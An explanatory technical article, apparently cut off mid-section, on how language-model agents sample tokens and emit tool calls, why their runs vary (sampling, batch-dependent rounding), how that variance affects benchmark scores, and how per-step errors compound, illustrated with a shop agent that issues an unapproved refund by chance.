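# How Language-Model Agents Generate Actions, and Why Their Behaviour Is Hard to Constrain

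## How a language model produces a tool call

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model picks the actions. The model can only read and produce text. Software around it treats some of its output as commands, runs them (a database search, a file edit, a payment) and returns the results as more text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, processes its output, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress.

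Most of the rules that companies want their agents to follow are easy to write down, but getting a text generator to follow them is harder. The usual explanations are that the output is random, that it depends on everything in the model's input, that rare outputs eventually occur, and that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. How much each one explains depends on exactly how the model produces an action.

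For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent has four tools. `look_up_order` takes an order number and returns the order's contents and price; `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount and sends the money back; `send_email` takes an address and a text; `done` closes the case. The shop's one rule is that a manager must approve any refund above $100. This set-up is realistic, and OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes refunds for lost orders among its examples.

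### From text to the next token

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its ID number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. In an example from Sebastian Raschka (2026), "The capital of Germany is" becomes 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. The model returns its scores, and the software draws 19846, the token for "Berlin". Developers commonly build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. An invented name such as `issue_refund` normally takes two or three.

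The model proper is a function from a sequence of token IDs to a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A logit can be any number, and only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

```
p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The result is the next-token distribution, which gives every token a positive probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

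Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, `send`, `issue` and `done`, which begin the names of three of the shop's tools, and the model gave them logits of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities in the third column.

| Token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 |
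|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send` | 3 | 0.844 | 0.980 | 0.881 |
| `issue` | 1 | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| `done` | 0 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0 |

The model computes only the logits. A separate decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here `send`; Barolo notes that it tends to produce repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. This is like laying the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and drawing a random number in that range. A number below 0.844 selects `send`, one from 0.844 to 0.958 selects `issue`, and anything higher selects `done`.

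Temperature changes the lengths of those stretches. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them to 6, 2 and 0, and the chance of `issue` falls from about one in nine to about one in 56. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Plain sampling from a full-sized vocabulary can pick unsuitable tokens fairly often, even when each one is very unlikely. If 100,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, one of them will be picked in every ten draws on average. Developers therefore often exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list whose total reaches p, and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p at 0.9 in the example, `send` alone falls short at 0.844, but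 `send` and `issue` together reach 0.958, so `done` is dropped and its probability becomes exactly zero. One argument about safety relies on this zero. Temperature can change which tokens top-p keeps. If the software applies a temperature of 0.5 before top-p at 0.9, `send` reaches 0.980 by itself and is always chosen.

Commercial models work in the same way, though an agent's developer may have little control over the provider's decoding settings. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, and according to its *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026, the same parameters can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. The choice of words is still random, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a random number determines which of two suitable words the model picks. The watermark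 derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words, and changes nothing else about the draw.

Once the decoding rule has picked a token, the software appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the rule picks a special stop token or the text reaches a maximum length. Left-to-right generation never changes an earlier token, so a bad choice stays in the input for every later token.

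### How tools enter the context

The four tools of the shop's agent reach the model only as text. The developer writes a definition for each tool, and the service puts the definitions into the context, which is the full sequence of tokens the model bases its output on. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists the parts of a definition as a name, a plain-language description, and a JSON schema, a standard way of listing the arguments and their types. Anthropic's service uses these definitions to assemble a system prompt, which opens with a sentence stating that the model has access to a set of tools, continues with formatting instructions and the tool definitions, and ends with the developer's own instructions and some configuration. OpenAI also inserts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax it has trained the model on, and bills them as input tokens.

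A definition for the refund tool might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Send money back to the customer. Refunds
     above 100 USD need a manager's approval first.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The shop's rule appears here as a sentence in the description. The tokenizer turns it into IDs, and it affects the outcome only by changing the logits, as the customer's message also does. The schema would accept an amount of 140 or 14,000. The code that pays out the money is not in the context. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that Claude receives the schema and the returned result, but never the implementation.

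Tool definitions can be added to the model's context during a run. With Anthropic's tool search, a developer can mark tools as deferred, and Anthropic leaves their definitions out of the context until the model searches for them. An agent with hundreds of tools can therefore start with only some of their definitions.

### How the model marks a call

To act on a model's output, the software has to distinguish commands from ordinary prose. OpenAI (2025) has published the full format, called Harmony, for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Harmony divides all text into messages, each with a header and content. The header names a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Assistant messages, which are the model's own output, also have a channel. The `final` channel is for text the user should see, `analysis` is for the model's reasoning, and `commentary` is normally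 for calls to the developer's functions.

The format has seven special tokens, which mark the start of a message, its end, the switch from header to content, the channel, the data type of a call's arguments, the end of the whole response, and a tool call. When the shop's agent issues a refund, the model first opens an assistant message on the `analysis` channel, produces a line or two of reasoning and closes the message. It then opens another on the `commentary` channel, with `functions.issue_refund` as the recipient. After that it produces the data-type marker with the word `json`, the marker that separates header from content, the arguments `{"order_id": "4417", "amount": 140}`, and finally the marker for a tool call.

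That last marker is an ordinary vocabulary entry, number 200012. The model gives it a logit at every position in the text it generates, and the agent acts when the decoding rule picks it in the right place. No separate mechanism handles the step from talking to acting. The format is also only a learned pattern. OpenAI warns that describing a required output format in the prompt influences the model but does not guarantee the result, and that guaranteeing it requires enforcing a grammar during sampling, by masking the tokens that would break the format. OpenAI also says in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* that prompts in the wrong format lead at the very least to worse function calling.

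Developers who use a model through a commercial service seldom see any of this. The provider parses the raw tokens and delivers a tidy object. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows its shape, here with the shop's details filled in:

```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "look_up_order",
  "input": {"order_id": "4417"}
}
```

A tool call is a string of tokens that the model generates and a program reads. Anthropic's published prompt template for tool use includes a note to the model that its output need not be valid XML, because the program will parse it with regular expressions (a language for matching patterns in text).

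### The agent loop

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." The developer's program sends a request with the tool definitions and the conversation so far. If the response has the stop reason `tool_use`, the program extracts the tool name and arguments, runs the matching code, and sends a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's response and the tool's result. This repeats until a response has a different stop reason, such as a finished answer, a refusal or the length limit. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) likewise has the generative model propose actions and the surrounding architecture validate, enact, bound and record them.

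Anthropic can run the loop for web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, in which case the tool has usually finished before the developer's program receives any record of the call. A shop can inspect each call to `issue_refund` before it takes effect, because that tool runs in the shop's own code, but it cannot do the same for a search that runs on the provider's servers.

If the model makes a malformed call, such as one missing a required argument, the harness can return an error message as the tool result. The model can then use that message as context for another attempt. According to Anthropic, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

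The harness also controls what the model reads on the next round, which may not be the full history. OpenAI advises developers to drop old reasoning text once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while tool calls continue, because gpt-oss models can call tools in the middle of their reasoning and need the earlier part to carry on. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers to pass the model's thinking back unmodified in tool loops. Other harnesses cut the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If a summary leaves out the sentence about managers, the rule is no longer in the context and cannot affect later logits.

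### One refund, token by token

A customer writes that the espresso machine from order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The context contains the four tool definitions, the rule and this message. The model generates some brief reasoning and then a call to `look_up_order`. Random sampling is unlikely to change the choice of tool here, because the model assigns nearly all the probability to the token that begins that tool's name. The harness runs the query and appends the result: one espresso machine, $140, delivered on Tuesday.

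The model runs again. This time it writes the reasoning text "The order is genuine and the item arrived broken", then the header of a new call, stopping just before the tool's name. The logits of 3, 1 and 0 apply at this point. Under the rule, the right continuation is `send`, for an email asking a manager to approve the refund. But the random number is 0.87, so the software takes `issue`. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

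| Position in the call | Leading candidates | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the tool name | `send` 0.844, `issue` 0.114, `done` 0.042 | `issue` |
| Rest of the name | `_refund` 0.999 | `_refund` |
| Order number | `4417` 0.998 | `4417` |
| Amount | `140` 0.90, `100` 0.08 | `140` |
| After the closing brace | call marker 0.99 | call marker |

At most of these positions, only one token is plausible. After `issue`, only one tool name fits, and the model simply copies the order number. (The table leaves out brackets, quotation marks and field names, which are even more predictable.) The outcome for the shop depended on two tokens. A random number of 0.80 at the first row would have produced the email to the manager. At the fourth row, the token `100` would have produced a refund that leaves the customer $40 short but breaks no rule.

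The parser now finds a well-formed call to an existing tool with arguments of the right types, and the harness pays out $140. No step described so far compares 140 with 100. The payment confirmation enters the context, the model generates an email telling the customer about the refund, and a call to `done` closes the case. The run's trajectory is the full record of the task, outputs, calls and results, in order.

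Multiplying the probabilities down the table gives 0.114 × 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.101. This is the probability of one particular way of writing the call after one piece of reasoning, not the agent's overall probability of making the unapproved refund.

### The probability of an action

Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, describe a system that operates phone apps, and their definitions fit any agent of this kind. The history h is everything that has happened so far. A context function turns h into the finite token sequence c that the model reads. The model then generates a string y of K tokens, with probability

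```
p(y | h) = p(y_1 | c) × p(y_2 | c, y_1) × … × p(y_K | c, y_1, …, y_(K−1))
```

Each factor is the probability of the token at that position after temperature and truncation, since the software samples from that distribution. Finally, a deterministic parser maps the string, which includes the reasoning and formatting, to an action, which is only the part that reaches the outside world.

Since different strings can lead to the same action, the probability of an action a is a sum:

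```
P(a | h) = Σ p(y | h),   over every string y with parse(y) = a
```

This function, which gives the probability of each action for a given history, is the agent's policy in the technical sense. It depends on both the model and the harness, so changing the parser or the way the context is built changes the policy even if the model's weights stay the same.

Some of the strings that produce the same action differ only in trivial ways. In Harmony, the recipient of a call can appear in either of two places in the header. JSON allows the amount to come before or after the order number and allows spaces between the fields. The same text can be made of different tokens, so `issue_refund` could be `issue` and `_refund` or `issue_` and `refund`. Parsers also allow some variation. For example, the Harmony parser in vllm-mlx, an open-source program for running models, has a pattern that accepts any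 of five markers, or the end of the text, as closing a block.

The reasoning text before the call can vary far more than the call itself. The model could have written an enormous number of different sentences before issuing the same refund. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^265 possible texts of 50 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but there are still far too many plausible ones to list.

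A sum over many possible texts would be easy to compute, even for long texts, if each token depended only on the two or three before it. A program could group together all texts that end in the same few tokens and handle each group once. But a language model conditions on the entire context, so two pieces of reasoning that differ in their first word can give different probabilities for the tool name a hundred tokens later. The program therefore cannot group them, and an exact calculation would need a separate run of the model for every beginning of every text, which is infeasible.

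Someone who has the model's weights can compute the probability of a call after a given piece of reasoning. This can be very different from the probability under the agent's policy, which averages over all the reasoning the model might produce. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten the shop agent's reasoning mentions the need for approval, and the chance of an unapproved refund is then 0.01. In the tenth run the reasoning omits it, and the chance is 0.6. The overall probability of an unapproved refund is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069. An engineer who computed the probability from one typical run would get 1 per cent, although the true rate is almost 7 per cent.

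The sum would be much smaller without the reasoning. Some of Anthropic's models accept a setting that forces a tool call. The service writes the start of the reply so that it begins with the call, with no thinking first, and the sum then covers only the ways of filling in a short piece of JSON. Anthropic notes that its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject this setting. On Opus 5.5, thinking is always on, and by default Anthropic returns the thinking blocks with empty text, so a shop using that model through the service cannot read the reasoning behind the call the model made, let alone add up the alternatives.

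Someone with access to the model's probabilities can add up those of the known strings that produce an action. The sum is a lower bound on the action's probability, because the missing strings can't reduce the total. Running the agent many times from the same history and counting how often it takes the action gives an estimate, though a poor one for rare actions.

Refunds of $140 and $139.99 are different actions under the formula, but both break the rule if no manager has approved them. The shop therefore cares more about the total probability of all forbidden actions than about the probability of one exact call. Calculating that total requires a further sum over every amount above $100 and every order number. For `send_email`, the forbidden set is even harder to define because the text argument can hold anything, including a promise of money that the shop never meant to pay.

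Diffusion language models such as LLaDA2 and DiffusionGemma start from a sequence of masked or random tokens and refine the whole sequence over several steps instead of writing from left to right, as Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Only What You've Signed Up For*. Models that start from masked tokens keep each token once they have filled it in, while those that start from random tokens can change a position repeatedly until the last step. An agent built on either type still has a parser that reads the finished string, so the probability of an action is still the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that parse to it, but the model no longer gives each string's probability as a product of next-token probabilities.

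## Why the same agent acts differently from one run to the next

The shop's agent paid out $140 without approval because of one random number. Most people who call agents random mean this kind of draw, but some use the word for other things, which have different remedies.

Sampling is random because someone chose a decoding rule that draws tokens at random. Software normally computes the draws from a starting number called a seed, so a developer who controls the seed can replay them.

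An agent's implementation can also introduce randomness, so that two identical requests produce different logits. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities it returned. The values fluctuated around their averages. Sampling cannot be the cause, because the model computes these values before a token is sampled.

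An agent is unpredictable when the people running it cannot tell in advance what it will do, which is different from being random. Anyone can predict that 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will give about 5,000 heads, although each toss is random. A cryptographic hash function is deterministic, but nobody can say what it will output for a new input without running it.

### Why temperature 0 does not repeat exactly

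Two identical requests often get different replies even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. This happens because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

A computer stores most numbers with a fixed number of digits and rounds after every addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a three-digit example in which 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the total. With three digits, adding 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding them in pairs gives 100 and 0.8, and their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101. A language model computes its logits from many long sums, so the order of addition can change them too.

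The order varies with the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish at unpredictable moments, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly wrong for language models. It ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with four numbers per request. If one request is alone in the batch, some cores would be idle, so the GPU program splits the sum into two halves and adds them in parallel. If four requests share the batch, there is enough work for the cores without splitting the sums, and one core adds each request's numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same customer's sum would be 101 when the server is quiet and 100 when it is busy. The server would produce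 the same results again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but the shop sees only its own request, so the result looks random to the shop.

Real rounding differences are much smaller than in this example, and they usually don't change which token is most likely unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks "butter".

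Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this noise by running four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips with different batches. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 varied much less. A likely reason is that, under the softmax function, a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 for a token at 0.5 and only 0.001 for one at 0.999. In the shop's refund, the batch would hardly affect the copied order number. It could slightly move the boundary at 0.844 between `send` and `issue`, and a random number very close to the boundary could then land on either side. The noise can therefore change which token the agent picks even when it samples with a fixed seed.

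Near-ties are rare at any one position, but a long text has many positions where one can occur. Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-235B answer "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two texts for each request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens. After the first difference, they matched at almost no positions, because every later token depends on the changed one.

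At temperature 0, the main risk for the shop is therefore a near-tie earlier, in the reasoning, between a sentence that leads to the approval rule and one that doesn't. A tie at the tool's name is less of a worry, since `send` at 0.844 has a safe lead.

### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU programs to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman then came out the same, but the new programs were slower. A test load of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard settings and 42 seconds with the faster of the two deterministic versions.

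Other groups measured bigger losses and then found ways to reduce them. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang, a widely used open-source server for language models, with 11 simultaneous requests. When just one request needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slow programs, and speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their own system generates at full speed, recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. Zhao and colleagues instead add dummy entries to each batch during generation to keep its size constant. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues had reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times that of standard settings in *Detent* (2026), compared with between 1.67 and 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and its rival vLLM. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek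 has built batch-invariant programs into both training and inference "with minimal performance overhead".

Speed is thus becoming a weak reason to tolerate the noise, but it is less clear that existing deterministic modes are fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state get bit-identical logits at every output position. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. Three of the four configurations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B all four failed some comparisons of every type, including tests that changed only the batch or only how the server split up a long prompt. Their own engine, for which they have a machine-checked proof under stated assumptions, passed all 5,488 comparisons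 across seven models.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests in which results were identical to the last bit, but those tests fixed the type of chip, the software versions, the number format and the number of GPUs sharing the work. A business that rents a model through a commercial service controls none of these. The model behind the service can also change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months, and at one provider, Fireworks, they detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints.

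Making a model always produce the same output for the same input would be less useful for an agent than for a chatbot. A tool may return a different stock level or time of day on the second run, and from that point the model's context is different.

### How far the runs drift apart

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much the behaviour of agents that fix software varies between runs. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a report of a problem in a real program and must change the code to fix it, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on every task, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

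Most published results come from a single run per task. When each configuration was run ten times, its highest and lowest scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. Many papers report improvements of two or three points, which a single run cannot support given this much variation. At the typical level of noise, detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes 36.

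Runs of the model DeepSWE-preview in a minimal harness called nano-agent diverged early in trajectories that were thousands of tokens long. The median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0.

One task shows how a trivial difference early in a run can change its outcome. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

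Averages over 500 tasks conceal most of this, because a task that flips from success to failure offsets another that flips the other way. Two further measures bring it out. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
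pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
```

averaged over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A task with eight successes in ten attempts gets a pass@5 of 1, since any five attempts must include a success, and a pass^5 of 56/252, or 0.22. Pass@1 is simply the average success rate.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Difference between pass@5 and pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
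| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4 points |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1 points |

The last column shows the chance that five attempts at a task include both a success and a failure. That chance is more than a third for DeepSWE-preview, although its overall score changes by only a few points from run to run.

The right measure depends on whether someone can check the result before it takes effect. A programmer can let the agent try five times and keep the version that passes the tests, so pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is a fair measure of the agent's usefulness. When the agent issues refunds for a shop, every run needs to be right because the shop can't choose the best of several attempts. The chance that all k attempts succeed, pass^k, is closer to measuring what the shop needs.

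### Which parts of the behaviour repeat

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions: consistency between runs under the same conditions, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often and how badly it breaks constraints). The paper adapts its measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

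The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, with web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

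Outcome consistency is their measure of whether an agent repeats its success or failure on a task:

```
C_out = (1/N) × Σ (2 p_t − 1)²
```

N is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs on task t that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent with 50 per cent accuracy would score 1 if it always solved the same half of the tasks, but would average about 0.2 over five runs if it had an even chance of success on each run of every task.

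Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues also compared runs by how often each type of action occurred and by the order of the actions. The frequencies were much more consistent than the order, a pattern they call "what but not when". Some of this gap comes from the measures themselves, because two runs with the same order must have the same frequencies, while runs with the same frequencies can differ in order. The gap still matters for the shop, whose rule requires the agent to email the manager before issuing a refund. An agent that always does both but sometimes issues the refund first breaks that rule.

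Over the 24 months of model releases, safety and the calibration of stated confidence improved noticeably, but consistency and models' ability to tell their own successes from failures improved little. Most models already coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, though many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their choice varies more between runs. The most common constraint violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models broke far fewer constraints overall.

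The study covered only 26 tasks, used one harness per benchmark, and relied on a language model to judge violations. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, so those models ran on their providers' default settings, and some of their inconsistency may come from ordinary sampling.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a more stable order of actions. Six models performed 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tool names but only 0.69 for the arguments. The tasks were short, averaging about two calls for the easy ones and three for the hard ones, which leaves little room for reordering, whereas GAIA's tasks can take many more steps.

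In Yagubyan's data, variation between runs in the sequence of actions predicted failure, but variation in the arguments did not. Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. The lack of a link to failure would not carry over to a tool like `issue_refund`, where the argument is the amount of money. Pass-or-fail scoring can also miss differences that matter. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), agents handled identical medical cases repeatedly, and in some cases the agent's orders for the patient changed from run to run while the verdict stayed the same.

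### What variability is good for

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate in nano-agent and did not stop it varying from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average of 31.4 per cent at temperature 1.0 and 20.4 per cent at temperature 0. Greedy decoding made no real difference to Devstral-2's average, which was 63.5 per cent at temperature 0.2 and 63.8 per cent at 0.

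Joshi and colleagues give general reasons to want variability. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer improves results on mathematical problems, but only if the lines differ. They also argue that testing an agent with one deterministic run per prompt underestimates risk, because such tests will probably miss a dangerous output that appears in a small share of samples. And if an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic agent, the same prompt will work every time. A customer of the shop who discovered the wording that gets an unapproved refund could share it with others.

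These are good arguments against greedy decoding, but they are weaker against deterministic inference in general, which is what Joshi and colleagues use them to criticise. Qin and colleagues' definition of deterministic inference fixes the sampler's starting state along with the prompt, so a developer can run the agent with a thousand different seeds, see how much its behaviour varies, and replay any run exactly. Numerical noise adds no useful variety and makes failures harder to investigate.

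### Whether a random agent can be constrained

A rule can constrain an agent without making its output any less random, because a random process can still have a limited set of outcomes. A die, for example, never shows a seven. Suppose the code behind `issue_refund` checks for a manager's approval before paying any amount above $100. The random number 0.87 would still select `issue`, and the model would still write the call, but the code would not pay the refund without that approval.

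*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes a general design that allows runs to differ but checks their results. The agent starts from an approved state and may take any path within a bounded working area. Its result becomes official only if it passes a check whose conditions were fixed in advance. Two runs may write quite different code and both pass, because the check covers only the properties that later steps depend on. The paper illustrates the design with worked examples but does not test it experimentally, and the protection it offers is only as good as the check's conditions.

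Removing the randomness, however, would not make the agent follow the rule. In the earlier example, the chance of an unapproved refund was 0.01 when the reasoning mentioned approval and 0.6 when it didn't. If the refund depends on a single choice of tool name, greedy decoding would cut the 0.01 to zero and raise the 0.6 to 1. For any given message, the agent would then either always follow the rule or always break it. Qin and colleagues make the same point about their own proof, using the example of an engine that is deterministic because it outputs token number zero forever.

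Testing a deterministic agent shows what it will do only in the exact context tested. The next customer has a different order number and describes the damage in different words, so the agent receives a new input, and the shop would not know in advance which messages lead to which action.

Randomness weakens the evidence from tests. At the overall rate of unapproved refunds in the earlier example, 6.9 per cent, an agent would get through ten trials without one about half the time. A developer testing such an agent therefore has to estimate how often it fails, because one clean run is only weak evidence that the next will be clean.

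Whether an action is checked before it takes effect matters more than how much the agent varies between runs. A software team can let a coding agent produce a different patch on every run, because the patch has no effect until someone accepts it. Mandl and colleagues note that an action with irreversible effects may need to be checked before it happens. A refund is nearly irreversible, because once the $140 has reached the customer's account, the shop can only ask for it back.

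## How probabilities combine over many steps

The shop's agent settled its complaint in a few actions, but an agent that repairs software may take hundreds. According to a well-known argument, errors must then accumulate until the agent almost certainly fails. The argument relies on multiplying probabilities and on some assumptions about errors, and most of the dispute is about the assumptions.

### The probability of a whole run

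A run alternates between the agent's actions and the environment's responses, such as a database result, an error message or a customer's reply. Let h_0 be the task, a_t everything the model writes at step t, and o_t the response. The history h_t is then h_(t−1) followed by a_t and o_t. The probability of a trajectory of T steps is

```
P(trajectory) = Π  P(a_t | h_(t−1)) × Q(o_t | h_(t−1), a_t),   t = 1 … T
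```

where P gives the agent's probabilities and Q the environment's. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, has almost the same formula, but in its version each response depends only on the latest call. That is too simple for the shop, because a second refund on order 4417 gets a different response once the first has gone through. *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory* (2025) handles such cases by giving the environment a hidden state. Tool calls can change this state, and the agent learns of the change only through later responses.

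Suppose the agent looks up the order with probability 0.98 and the database returns it with probability 0.99. The agent then pays without approval with probability 0.069, its average rate in the earlier example, and the payment goes through with probability 0.99. The probability that all four steps happen is the product of these, about 0.066. The shop's developer can change the first and third probabilities by changing the agent, but the second and fourth depend on the database and the payment service.

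Each action affects later ones by adding text to the context, and it may also change the environment they act on. A small early difference can therefore lead to a quite different course of action, as it did in the two attempts to repair Django.

The number of possible sequences of calls grows exponentially with length. Counting only which of the shop's four tools is called at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten calls and about a trillion sequences of 20. Nobody could review them all, but a large number of possibilities does not by itself make an agent unpredictable. If one tool has a probability of 0.99 at every step, one sequence accounts for 90 per cent of ten-step runs. Over 100 steps, the most likely sequence accounts for only 37 per cent of runs.

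### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same multiplication to argue that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". His Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) defines e as the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "not controllable" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The trade publication PPC Land reported that he repeated this conclusion at New York University in September 2025.

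The argument carries over from tokens to an agent's steps. Let p be the probability that a step is right. If every step has the same p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then

```
P(success over t steps) = p^t
H(s) = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

H(s) is the horizon, the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s.

| Step accuracy p | Success over 100 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% |
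|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

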